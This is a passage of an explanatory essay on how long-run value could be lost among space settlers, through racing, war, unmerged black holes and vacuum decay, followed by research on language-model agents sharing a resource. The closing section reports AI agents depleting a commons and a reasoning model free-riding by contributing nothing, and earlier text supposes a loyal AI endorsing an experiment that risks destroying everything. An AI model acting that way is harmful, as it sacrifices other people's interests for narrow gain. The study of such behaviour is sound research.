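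People not yet born are in the same position. When one member of a group of a thousand does something that costs each member 0.1, the other 999 can easily raise the 9.9 it takes to make that person hold back. If only fifty of the thousand are alive at the time, the other forty-nine lose 4.9 between them. They will not pay 9.9 to avoid that, even with perfect AIs and free bargaining, unless they care about the 950 who come later.

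## Losses that do not come from speed

Even if people agreed not to race to the stars, and travel used almost no resources, much could still be lost after the stars had owners. Owners could use their resources too early, refuse to combine them, fight over them, or destroy everyone's, including their own.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg warned in *Space races* that people who use resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. The figure comes from a theory in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) that advanced alien civilisations may be aestivating, or sleeping through the summer, until the universe is cold enough to compute using little energy.

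The theory relies on the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never falls. A computer that erases one bit of memory turns two possible states into one, so it has to push some entropy out into its surroundings, usually as heat. This takes an energy of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever receives the heat. Computers can avoid most erasures by working in steps that they can undo, but they still have to erase errors.

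Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, where one joule can erase about 4 × 10²² bits. The expansion of the universe will keep cooling space for another 1.4 trillion years or so, until the temperature levels off near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees and one joule can erase about 4 × 10⁵² bits. The energy in the Earth's mass would then power more computation than the entire observable universe could today. A more realistic plan might stop at a hundred-millionth of a degree, below which cooling no longer reduces errors. One joule would still erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can now.

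An owner has to be very secure to wait that long. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation has solved its coordination problems and can keep what it owns, and they accept that it makes sense to use resources early in a dangerous environment. On their figures, the gain from waiting grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 20 billion years. For someone with linear preferences, waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything is below about one in 20 billion per year. Few owners with billions of rivals could be that confident.

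### Why early spending may cost much less

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that nobody has a reason to wait yet. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that a computer must send its waste heat into the background radiation of space. But an owner can also put the entropy into their own matter. If they have a hot tank and a cold tank, an engine running between them can power the erasures and push the entropy into the cold tank, until both tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits they can erase is

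*N* = (*S*<sub>max</sub> − *S*) / ln 2

where *S* is the entropy their matter has now and *S*<sub>max</sub> is the most it could hold, both in units of *k*. The difference between the two is called negentropy. The temperature of space does not appear in the formula, so the owner can erase as many bits today as in a trillion years.

Waiting begins to pay only when someone controls all the matter within reach and has used up every such difference in it. From then on, patience matters a great deal. Suppose the owner's matter is as warm as space, and space then cools to a hundredth of its temperature. Each time the owner runs an engine on the difference, their matter cools to match space. The formula that Bennett and colleagues derive gives these results for equally spaced rounds of cooling:

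| How often the owner uses the difference | Bits erased (relative units) |
|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 94 |
| Twice | 13 |
| Four times | 4 |
| A hundred times | 0.1 |

Even an owner at this stage could put off waiting by building large containers, trapping some of the background radiation inside and using it as a new cold tank. Even burnt-out matter would do for the containers. Bennett and colleagues' rebuttal weakens the case for waiting, but they also conclude that a cooling universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize as much of it as possible, which strengthens the motive for a race.

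Insecure owners could still waste a lot by hurrying. Moving a computation forward creates a kind of friction, and the entropy produced by each step is inversely proportional to the time it takes. An owner who feared an invasion and squeezed a thousand years of computing into one would lose about a thousand times as much to friction per step. This is a serious loss, but far smaller than a factor of 10³⁰. Sandberg confirmed that his critics had summarised his argument fairly, and their reply relies only on ordinary thermodynamics, so the 10³⁰ figure is a poor guide to how much would be lost by using resources early.

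### Black holes that people keep to themselves

In 2009 Wei Dai pointed out that separate owners could lose value just by staying separate. A given mass can hold the most entropy as a black hole, and a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one unit of mass. Two separate black holes can hold 1² + 1² = 2 units of entropy, but a combined one can hold 2² = 4. If Alice and Bob value computation and entropy limits it, then by staying separate they lose half of what they could have had.

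If *n* owners keep equal black holes separate, the holes can hold *n* units in total, while a single combined hole could hold *n*². Staying separate therefore loses a fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of the possible capacity, or 99% for a hundred owners. The same formula happens to give the share of Galaxy 1 that players burn in the contest for Galaxy 2.

Larger black holes are colder. One with the mass of a billion suns is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ degrees above absolute zero, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will stay colder than space for another 520 billion years. People who could put their waste heat into one would get much of the benefit of a colder universe without waiting.

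Dividing the gains is fairly easy. If Alice has 3 units of mass and Bob has 2, they get 9 and 4 alone but 25 together. Wei Dai proposed using the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they add across every order in which people could join. Alice adds 9 if she comes first and 21 if she comes second, so she gets 15. Bob adds 4 or 16, so he gets 10. The shares are proportional to their masses, and both do better than they would alone. Someone who stays out takes nothing from the others, unlike a cheat in the contest for Galaxy 2. But nobody can take back matter that has fallen into a black hole, so people would want a guarantee of access before they contributed.

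Distance is a bigger obstacle. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that settlers who sent matter back to one supercluster from everywhere they could reach would use up about 92% of it on the way. About 2,700 superclusters' worth would arrive, out of an original 35,000. By the square rule, a single black hole of that mass could still hold about 200 times as much entropy as 35,000 separate black holes, each with the mass of one supercluster. If settlers could not use diffuse gas and dark matter as fuel, only about a hundredth as much would arrive, and they would do better to leave everything where it was.

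Owners who start out separately can still merge their black holes later, unless cosmic expansion has carried them out of each other's reach. And the loss matters only to people who want an enormous amount of computation; someone content with a pleasant planet would hardly notice it.

### Attack and defence between the stars

Sandberg's calculations of speed assume that nobody would invade a settled star, because its owner could destroy whatever the attackers came for. Suppose a star is worth 1 and sending a fleet uses resources worth 0.1. The attack is worthwhile if the attackers expect to capture more than a tenth of the star's value, so to deter them the owner must be at least 90% likely to destroy everything. If they attack anyway and the owner carries out the threat, nobody gets the star.

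A defender's threat to burn its own resources is useless against attackers who do not want the star for themselves. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation that cares above all about preventing suffering and meets another that plans to create a great deal of it. If the civilisation planning to create suffering burned its resources in self-defence, the attacker would have achieved its aim.

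It is unclear who would win a war over a star that both sides wanted intact. Defenders can stockpile far more at home than attackers can ship across space. But a call for reinforcements spreads outwards at the speed of light, and the forces attackers can bring against a point grow with the square of time. Sandberg and colleagues say the outcome depends on how the resources each side needs and those it can gather scale. They expect two large civilisations that meet at a border to be about equally strong, until cosmic expansion separates them by a gap no fleet can cross.

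Torres, who writes about existential risk, argued in Nautilus in 2018 that space settlers would probably end up at war. Their bodies and cultures would change until they barely understood one another. Each group would arm itself out of fear, and its neighbours would think it was preparing to attack. On Earth, a government can stop this escalation by enforcing the law, but a police ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away. Torres also doubted that fear of retaliation would keep the peace, because with billions of civilisations, a victim might not know which one to retaliate against.

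The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who co-wrote the aestivation paper, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies, scouting and the ability to concentrate their forces. He adds that raiders would have easier targets, since billions of stars in the galaxy would still be undefended even if settlers had claimed 99% of them. Torres had imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take as much energy as more than 3,000 suns would release if converted entirely into energy. The scattering would last at least 10 million years, giving the victims plenty of time to prepare.

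Torres's worry about retaliation matters less if defenders rely on destroying what the attacker wants to seize, since they can do that without knowing who is attacking. But Ćirković's point about undefended stars no longer holds once everything within reach has an owner, and people with linear preferences would still want more. He also expects aggression to fade because it is a product of biological evolution, but an AI could fight without that instinct if somebody else owned what its principal wanted. Ćirković accepts that different goals can cause conflict, but he wants evidence that they would often lead to war.

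A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at about 80%, and inferred that leaving settlers with locust-like values unrestrained might lose about 20% of the future's value. This amounts to assuming that everything is lost if attack has the advantage and nothing is lost if defence does. But Carlsmith worries that owners might have to build large arsenals to keep up with locusts, who could not be persuaded to avoid an arms race because they like weapons for their own sake. If a successful defence used up a tenth of all resources, the expected loss would rise from 20% to 28%.

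Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people tell him that defence would win. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) expected the opposite because destroying things has always been easier than building them. For example, countries took thousands of years to develop, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. JordanStone has since come to favour defence. These views are all guesses, and Ćirković himself notes that there are no serious strategic studies of interstellar war.

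### One settlement that ends everything

A strong defence would not help against a disaster that spreads through space and destroys whatever it reaches. The best-known candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may be metastable, resting above its lowest possible energy state like a ball in a hollow partway down a hill. If a small region fell into a lower state, the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and tear all matter apart.

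Whether space is metastable depends heavily on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, which physicists have measured to within about 0.4%. According to *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026), the measurements lie close to the boundary between stability and metastability, and space could still be stable. JordanStone notes that even if space is metastable, calculations suggest it is extremely unlikely to decay by itself. Ćirković calls the question speculation because physicists have no complete theory of what happens at the highest energies.

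The danger to settlers is that somebody might trigger the decay. Ordinary particle colliders are very unlikely to do so, because cosmic rays have often collided at much higher energies without triggering it. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety study of an American collider, describes an estimate by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that many of these collisions exceeded 100 million TeV, more than seven million times the 13 TeV of recent collisions at the Large Hadron Collider.

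Evidence from cosmic rays is less reassuring about what a determined engineer could do. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) calculates that collisions between a few particles are extremely unlikely to start the decay, however energetic they are. Many particles would have to come together in the right way, which has never happened among cosmic rays but might be possible in a futuristic collider. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey that asked experts to assume that space is metastable and estimate the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Of 20 experts, 11 answered 0%. Others argued that such technology could do anything the laws of physics allow.

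If it is possible, the number of settlements makes a large difference. Suppose each one has a chance *p* of triggering the decay in a given century, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* settlements does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

| Chance per settlement per century | Among a billion settlements | Among 100 billion settlements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 63% | Almost 100% |
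| 1 in 100 billion | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.01% | 1% |

The risk grows with time as well as with numbers. Toby Ord points out that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems faces 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Even in the bottom row, a 1% risk per century becomes a 63% risk over a hundred centuries.

Owners who count only their own losses would accept far too much of this risk. Suppose 100 billion people own one star each, and an experiment would make a star a millionth more valuable to its owner but has a one in 10 million chance of destroying everything. The owner expects to gain a millionth of a star and lose a ten-millionth, so a loyal AI that considered only the owner's gains and losses would recommend it. The expected loss across all owners is 10,000 stars. If every owner ran the experiment once, destruction would be practically certain.

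Some people might also want to end everything. JordanStone thinks their most likely motive would be to stop suffering on an enormous scale. The comment on Carlsmith's talk adds that someone with very few resources might be able to end everything unless there were safeguards everywhere.

JordanStone's conclusion that a galactic civilisation will almost certainly destroy itself eventually does not follow from the arithmetic alone. Because all settlements live under the same laws of physics, if there is a 50% chance that nobody can trigger vacuum decay, the total risk from it can never exceed 50%, however many settlements there are. That 50% is JordanStone's own guess, although the essay also lists other dangers, such as self-replicating weapons. The conclusion also requires the risk to stay high enough for long enough. If the risk began at 1% per century and halved every century, the total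 would never exceed about 2%.

Some settlers might also escape. A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would put some survivors permanently out of danger. Their escape would also depend on the expansion of the universe. Without expansion, if the decay began at a probe's starting point a billion years after the probe left at 99% of the speed of light, it would catch up after about 100 billion years. In the real universe, expansion would carry the most distant settlers out of reach before then. The decay could still destroy most, but not all, of what people had built.

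### How well supported each loss is

War is the best supported of these four ways to lose value. It requires only known physics and owners who want the same matter and can take or destroy it. The size of the loss is very uncertain because nobody has worked out whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

The loss from separate black holes comes next. The square rule is a standard result in theoretical physics, but it is less certain that people would want so much computation or could bring their matter together using few enough resources.

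The case for destruction by a single settlement is weaker, since more than half of the surveyed experts thought nobody could trigger vacuum decay even if space is metastable. The risk still deserves attention because the loss would be by far the largest.

The claim that early use wastes a factor of 10³⁰ has the least support. Bennett and colleagues' objection leaves only the smaller loss from computing in a hurry, and owners would have little reason to hurry if they felt safe from attack.

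## Whether careful and reflective people would keep their share

The people who took the most care may not be the ones who own what is left after a race, a war or an accident. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with half of the world's resources. Alice wants to think for a century before she decides what to do with a galaxy, and she refuses to put anyone in danger in the meantime. Bob wants to start now and is willing to endanger people. If Bob ends up with everything, Alice has lost as much as if it had all been destroyed, unless she sees some value in his plans.

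### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to expect that Alice would keep her half. It describes a world where humans control 99% of all resources and AIs with alien goals control 1%. It assumes that whatever those AIs could do to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally large group of humans could do something similar and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning useful for many different ends, because the humans do not yet know what they want. The same reasoning applies to two people. If Bob's AI makes a fortune from mining asteroids, Alice's AI can do the same and pay the money into her account. The two AIs act differently only at the end, when they use what they have gathered.

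The name comes from board games. In five-in-a-row, an extra stone never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same strategy.

Christiano relied on a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's model, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares always add up to 1, and players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Suppose Bob's party has 10 of 100 players and Alice's has the other 90. Alice's party can split into nine groups of ten, each choosing actions by the same method as Bob's party. All ten groups then have the same expected share, a tenth of the prize, so Alice's party can expect 90%.

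The proof works only if the total is fixed. Symmetry guarantees only that every group does as well as Bob's, and they could all do badly. In the contest for Galaxy 2, a hundred players who copy each other finish exactly equal, but they lose almost half of the two galaxies in the process.

Symmetry also protects only majorities. Taylor describes a game in which the prize goes to whoever picks the same action as most other players. If there are a thousand actions and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, everyone else together expects at most a thousandth of the prize. Symmetry would therefore not guarantee careful people any share if they were a minority. Copying is also harder in the real world, because what works depends on a person's situation. If Bob owns the only harbour, Alice cannot copy his plan to charge for its use.

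Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail and concludes that it is not really true, but close enough to be a useful starting point. One is that people differ in how much they spend on the distant future. If 99 people in a hundred spend a tenth of their resources on gaining long-term influence and the other person spends everything, that person does about 9% of the spending with 1% of the resources. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, which the majority could take back by taxing people who save. Wei Dai objected that people might realise on reflection that they should have cared more about the distant future all along, and by then they could have lost much of their influence over it.

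### The button game

In 2026 Wei Dai described a game in which copying fails even though both players reason perfectly. A and B compete for a single win, and both may lose. A would be fairly happy for B to win, but B gets nothing if A wins:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, the game ends, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

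To solve the game, start with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this and has to choose between

- pressing, which is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8;
- passing, after which B presses, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2;
- surrendering, which is worth 2.

A surrenders, so nobody presses the button, but B wins everything because B was willing to risk destruction. A cannot copy this strategy because B knows that A would rather lose than take the same risk.

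Moving second would not help A. B would press at once, because A would otherwise pass and leave B with only 1.5. A would then expect 1.2, even less than from surrendering. A would do better if B cared a little about A's winning. If A's win were worth more than 0.6 to B, a fifth of what B's own win is worth, B would pass when B's turn came, so A could safely pass too and would expect 2.5.

The result also depends on how dangerous the button is. If it ruined both players less than a third of the time, A would press it first. If it ruined them more than half of the time, B would not press it, and both players would pass. A surrenders only if the chance of ruin is between a third and a half.

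### Is the long run a fixed-sum contest?

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the contest would be close to fixed-sum once people had solved alignment. On this view, people who care about the distant future mostly want resources, and resources that one person gets are unavailable to everyone else. Greenblatt allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay. Greenblatt also accepted that defending a share might require unpleasant measures, such as living in a sealed bunker with little exposure to other people's ideas.

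Wei Dai answered that the total is not fixed, because racers can burn resources, wars can destroy them, and merged black holes can hold more entropy than separate ones. The physics of speed supports Greenblatt on racing, at least if long trips are possible. But a threat can transfer resources without destroying any. In the button game, the expected loss is zero, yet A gets none of the prize. If the real contest burned almost nothing, careful people could have either kept their share or given in to threats.

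The threat works only if someone can ruin other people's property as well as their own. Christiano gives the example of a 1% minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The other 99% cannot make the same threat, because they do not want the world destroyed. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem is. On Earth, a deadly pathogen might give someone that power. Between the stars, it is less clear that anyone would have it, since owners who burn their own star leave everyone else's intact, and vacuum decay, which could destroy other people's stars too, may be impossible to trigger.

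### Competition that no agreement can end

Carlsmith thinks discussions of competition often treat two different problems as one. The first is negative-sum competition, which everyone has a reason to end by agreement. The second is that good values could lose to values that are better at competing, in which case the winners would have no reason to stop.

His main example is locust-like values, which prize fast growth and consumption for their own sake. Someone who wants to fill the universe with paper clips would gladly agree not to burn galaxies, because they want to keep most of each one for paper clips. Someone with locust-like values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and would see such an agreement as a loss. If burning galaxies wins, even the patient settlers in Shulman's *Reflective Disequilibrium* (2012) would have to burn theirs to keep up.

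Whether burning wins depends on the physics of speed and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. It also matters whether anyone would have such values, and Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like ones are not very likely. Carlsmith concedes that he chose the locusts to suit the argument, since the assumption fails if even one possible set of values has an edge over good ones. Real competitors might not have such values, but he sees a pull towards them, because anyone who starts to value power or growth for itself may gain a small advantage. His only remedy is to stop such agents from arising or becoming powerful, and he is frightened by how much control this could take.

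### Other handicaps

Carlsmith points out that moral rules can be a handicap if rivals are willing to lie, cheat and steal. The most competitive strategy might also involve a lot of suffering or tyranny, which some people would count against it and others would not. People who don't care what their descendants value don't have to spend resources keeping those values stable. Some ideas may be easier to spread than others. People who don't stop to reflect may get ahead even though they make mistakes by their own standards.

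Some of these handicaps would cancel out if every AI served a human. Carlsmith agreed with a questioner that a handicap matters only if rivals do not share it. An AI that only wanted paper clips could threaten to release a plague that wouldn't harm it, but Bob could catch the plague too. He might also have moral rules of his own.

Persuasion is more worrying, because if an AI pursues whatever Alice wants, a rival can change her mind instead of defeating the AI. Christiano notes that she could protect herself by talking to others only under strict controls, but many people would find that too great a sacrifice. The danger is greatest for people who have not yet made up their minds.

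### Life among the locusts

A world won by locusts might still have some value. Carlsmith regrets the name, which makes these agents sound like pests. To keep winning, they would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and become as intelligent as they could. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Competition might also keep producing new ways of life, as it does in an ecosystem, instead of covering every planet with copies of the same thing.

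Carlsmith is less hopeful about the other things people value. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but he finds that harder to argue. Cooperation can be useful, but that gives the strong no reason to be kind to the weak. He doubts that whatever works well is beautiful, and gives missiles as a counterexample. He suggests that people might see such a future as they see nature today, which some admire and others find appalling. Unlimited competition could plausibly be really bad, and he thinks this is reason enough not to simply allow it. He also thinks the best futures would need limits on it.

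These doubts reduce the estimated loss without removing it. If Alice thought a galaxy full of locusts was worth a tenth as much as one of her own, she would still lose 90% of her galaxy's value if they took it.

### Leaving before knowing what for

A race could leave no time for reflection. With AI's help, engineers will probably learn to build the fastest probes that physics allows before anyone has worked out what to do with a galaxy. Whoever keeps thinking then falls behind, so everyone launches with goals they have not examined properly. The race would also take up computing power they could have used for thinking. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that this problem could destroy about as much value as locust-like values would.

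How much Alice would lose by hurrying depends on how exacting her goals would be after reflection. If her unexamined plan would achieve 90% of what she would want on reflection, she should launch at once. If it would achieve only 0.1%, she would do ten times better by finishing her thinking first, even if the delay left her with only 1% of the galaxies she could have had.

### When a late start wins

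Starting late does not always mean arriving late. Suppose a probe could leave now at speed *v*<sub>1</sub> or wait *d* years for better technology and leave at a higher speed *v*<sub>2</sub>. Over a distance of *L* light years, with speeds as fractions of the speed of light, *Space races* shows that the later probe arrives first if

*L*(1/*v*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*v*<sub>2</sub>) > *d*

The left side is the travel time that the higher speed saves. Over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion saves about a year, so it is worth waiting up to about a year to get it. Over the same distance, a gain from 0.99 to 0.999 of the speed of light would be worth a wait of up to 9.1 million years, but over the roughly four light years to the nearest star, it would be worth a wait of only about 13 days.

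Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology could improve no further. Alice could use that time to think without weakening her position. In this argument, however, waiting is an advantage only because probes get faster in the meantime, whether or not anyone uses the time to reflect.

Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) describes work by the astrophysicist René Heller on ships that are overtaken by faster ships launched later. Heller points out that the growth laws behind this problem break down near the speed of light. When probes fly as fast as they can survive, *v*<sub>2</sub> equals *v*<sub>1</sub>, the left side of the rule is zero, and every year of waiting puts Alice a year behind. Sandberg notes that launching first becomes more tempting at that point. A weaker group that would lose a fair race between mature technologies might do best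 to launch early and in secret.

Such a group would need very fast probes to keep its lead over long distances. The table shows how fast a probe would have to be to stay ahead of a rival that left a century later at almost the speed of light:

| Distance to the target | Speed needed to arrive first |
|---|---|
| 100 light years | 0.5*c* |
| 100,000 light years | 0.999*c* |
| 1 billion light years | 0.9999999*c* |

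People who launch too early would therefore win the nearest stars but lose most of the distant galaxies, which contain nearly all the matter. Once their probes can reach the last of these speeds, Alice can no longer spend a century thinking before she launches and still keep her share.

Even a one-year delay near home might be too long for Alice. Shulman has pointed out that if robots could double their numbers twelve times in a year, they would multiply 4,096-fold. Bob's robots could be on every asteroid before Alice's had started, leaving her nothing to build probes from. The delay rule does not help her here, because the distances are too short for higher speed to make up the lost time.

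Without rivals, people would have hardly any reason to hurry. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that light leaving today could reach places now up to 16.6 billion light years away. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. If everyone agreed to think for a thousand years before launching, they would lose about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable volume.

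### Orders that follow the probes

Alice could also launch probes now and decide later what they should do. Shulman suggested that probes could carry a simple instruction to obey further orders, and those orders would travel behind the frontier. The probes would claim galaxies and wait while she reflected. Light is faster than any probe, so orders she sent much later would still arrive. On Olson's figures, if her settlements spread at 99% of the speed of light, she could think for more than 160 million years before any of them passed out of reach of her orders.

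Messages in the other direction are a bigger problem. By the time a distant settlement exists, the expansion of the universe may have carried it too far away for its signals ever to get home. Olson's formula gives the share of the final volume from which settlements could communicate with home:

| What a settlement could do | Expansion at almost *c* | Expansion at 0.2*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Send a report home | 12.5% | 58% |
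| Send a report and receive a reply | 3.7% | 36% |

At the highest speeds, Alice would never hear from seven-eighths of the volume she had settled. She would have to send orders there without knowing what her probes had found, and would never learn whether they had obeyed. She could still communicate with nearby galaxies. Probes in the nearest large galaxy outside the Milky Way's group could exchange about 2,770 messages with home, each replying to the last.

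The plan also relies on Alice's AI to gather the right things before she knows what she wants. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may see that the opponent is getting the better position, but can do nothing about it without handing every move to an AI of their own. Christiano replied that the AI could work out which resources were useful by the same methods its rivals use. Alice only needs to tell it to gather influence that she can use later and to keep her in control of it.

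That answer works for resources with many uses, such as energy and matter, but copying a rival can use up things that have no substitute. Alice's AI might clear a forest to build launchers because Bob's AI was doing the same, and a century later Alice might decide that the forest was worth more to her than the stars. Wei Dai raised a similar objection but doubted that it applied to Christiano's proposal, under which humans would settle their goals within about a thousand years, before they had used most of the universe's resources. That reply is more convincing for distant galaxies than for the Earth, where the race would begin.

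Alice could instead send copies of herself. Olson cites estimates that a human brain holds some hundreds of terabytes of information, while DNA can store hundreds of petabytes per gram, so a record of her mind might weigh about a milligram. A copy at each galaxy could look around, reflect and decide without waiting for orders from home. But the copies would have different experiences and could reach different conclusions. Most could not consult the original Alice, who might not approve of their decisions.

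## What AI agents do when they share a resource

Game theory predicts what an AI would do if it always found the best move for the person directing it. To see what AI agents do in practice, researchers have given groups of them a shared resource and measured how long it lasted. Most of these agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### Five fishers and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish in one lake. Many later studies build on it. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then the catches become public and the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit, but die out if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. A run lasts up to 12 months.

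The group does best by catching 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, because the other 50 grow back to 100. Each agent then gets 120 tonnes over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20.

Piatti and colleagues also used a pasture and a river with the same arithmetic. In each run, one model played all five agents. The table combines the three settings:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average catch per agent (120 is the most possible) |
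|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 32 |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 20–24 |

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of these failures to models that could not work out how their catches would affect the stock. The models best at calculating a sustainable catch also tended to keep the resource going longest. Selfishness alone does not explain the failures, because a selfish agent can also gain from restraint. If the other four agents catch 10 tonnes each, it can take the remaining 60 in the first month, but it would get twice as much from a year of restraint.

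When the researchers stopped the four best models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. The resource lasted four months longer on average when agents were reminded that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. But the reminder also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it is unclear whether they reasoned better or just used the number. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which tests other ways for agents to coordinate in GovSim, leaves out this reminder because it supplies reasoning that the agents should produce themselves.

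### Whose interests the agents serve

Piatti and colleagues worded GovSim's standard instructions to avoid making agents cooperative or greedy. The results therefore show how the models behave by default, which may differ from how they would behave on behalf of a user.

Telling agents to be fair in an experiment tests whether they can follow a rule of restraint, but not whether people would give their own AIs such a rule.

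Agents told to maximise their own take are more like the loyal AIs of people who care only about themselves. In one version of GovSim, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before they were joined by a newcomer told to pursue its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch from 66 to 35. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. *Theory of Scene* tells every agent to maximise its own long-run harvest and doesn't let the agents talk.

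An agent that serves a real person has to act on that person's mix of selfishness and concern for others. To learn what people ask their agents to do when their own money is at stake, researchers have to run experiments with real people and real money.

### Do models that reason more contribute less?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, with older kinds of language model in a game about contributing to a shared good. Seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. If all seven share one pot, a token in it is worth 1.6 to the group but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore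 does better by giving nothing, unless the others reward or punish it.

| Player | Reasoning model? | Average contribution out of 20 | How often it gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | – | 18.3 | Almost never by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
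| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models gave less on average, and o1-mini's output included the explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort never gave 5 tokens or fewer, and mostly gave about half of what it had. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

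The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for, so o1-mini was not following a selfish user's orders. If it had been, its advice would have been correct for each agent individually. But its agents were playing against others that reasoned the same way, so they earned only 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o's. The earlier example of a thousand people has the same outcome when loyal AIs serve indifferent principals.

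*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites this result along with a later one in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they had nothing to lose by doing so. It concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation. In GovSim, weak reasoning was the main cause of failure. Better reasoning helps agents see that a resource will run out, but it also helps them notice when they would gain by letting others make the sacrifice.

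### Punishments, laws and contracts

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents could choose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. An agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens ends up with about 15.4 more than if it had contributed them all. If the other six agents each spent 1 token punishing it, it would lose 18 and would have done better to contribute. But each of the six would keep its own token by leaving the punishment to the others.

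People in the earlier study punished each other 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and Llama 3.3, the most generous, hardly punished at all. Rewards may be enough among agents that already cooperate, but they might not work against a determined free-rider, and the lasting human systems Ostrom studied used penalties.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents in GovSim's fishery write their own laws and vote on them. Laws that pass are binding and can fine agents for catching too much, move fish from one agent to another, or expel a member. The hardest versions of the game have just enough fish for all five to survive, or too few. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but voted them down. More reasoning and a reserve of fish set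 aside in advance each helped somewhat.

These votes may not have been mistakes, since people might also refuse to expel a neighbour who would then starve. But the experiment shows that a group can know which rule would save it, be able to enforce that rule and still not adopt it. The researchers could also change how willing the agents were to sacrifice themselves or others, so the outcome would depend partly on what principals asked for.

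Contracts can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. In the game with the common pot, each token given returns about 0.23 to every agent, including the giver, so the giver loses about 0.77. If the other six agents each agree to pay the giver 0.13 per token, it receives 0.78, slightly more than it loses, and each of the six still gains about 0.1. All seven could sign the same contract, and each would then have a reason to give all its tokens.

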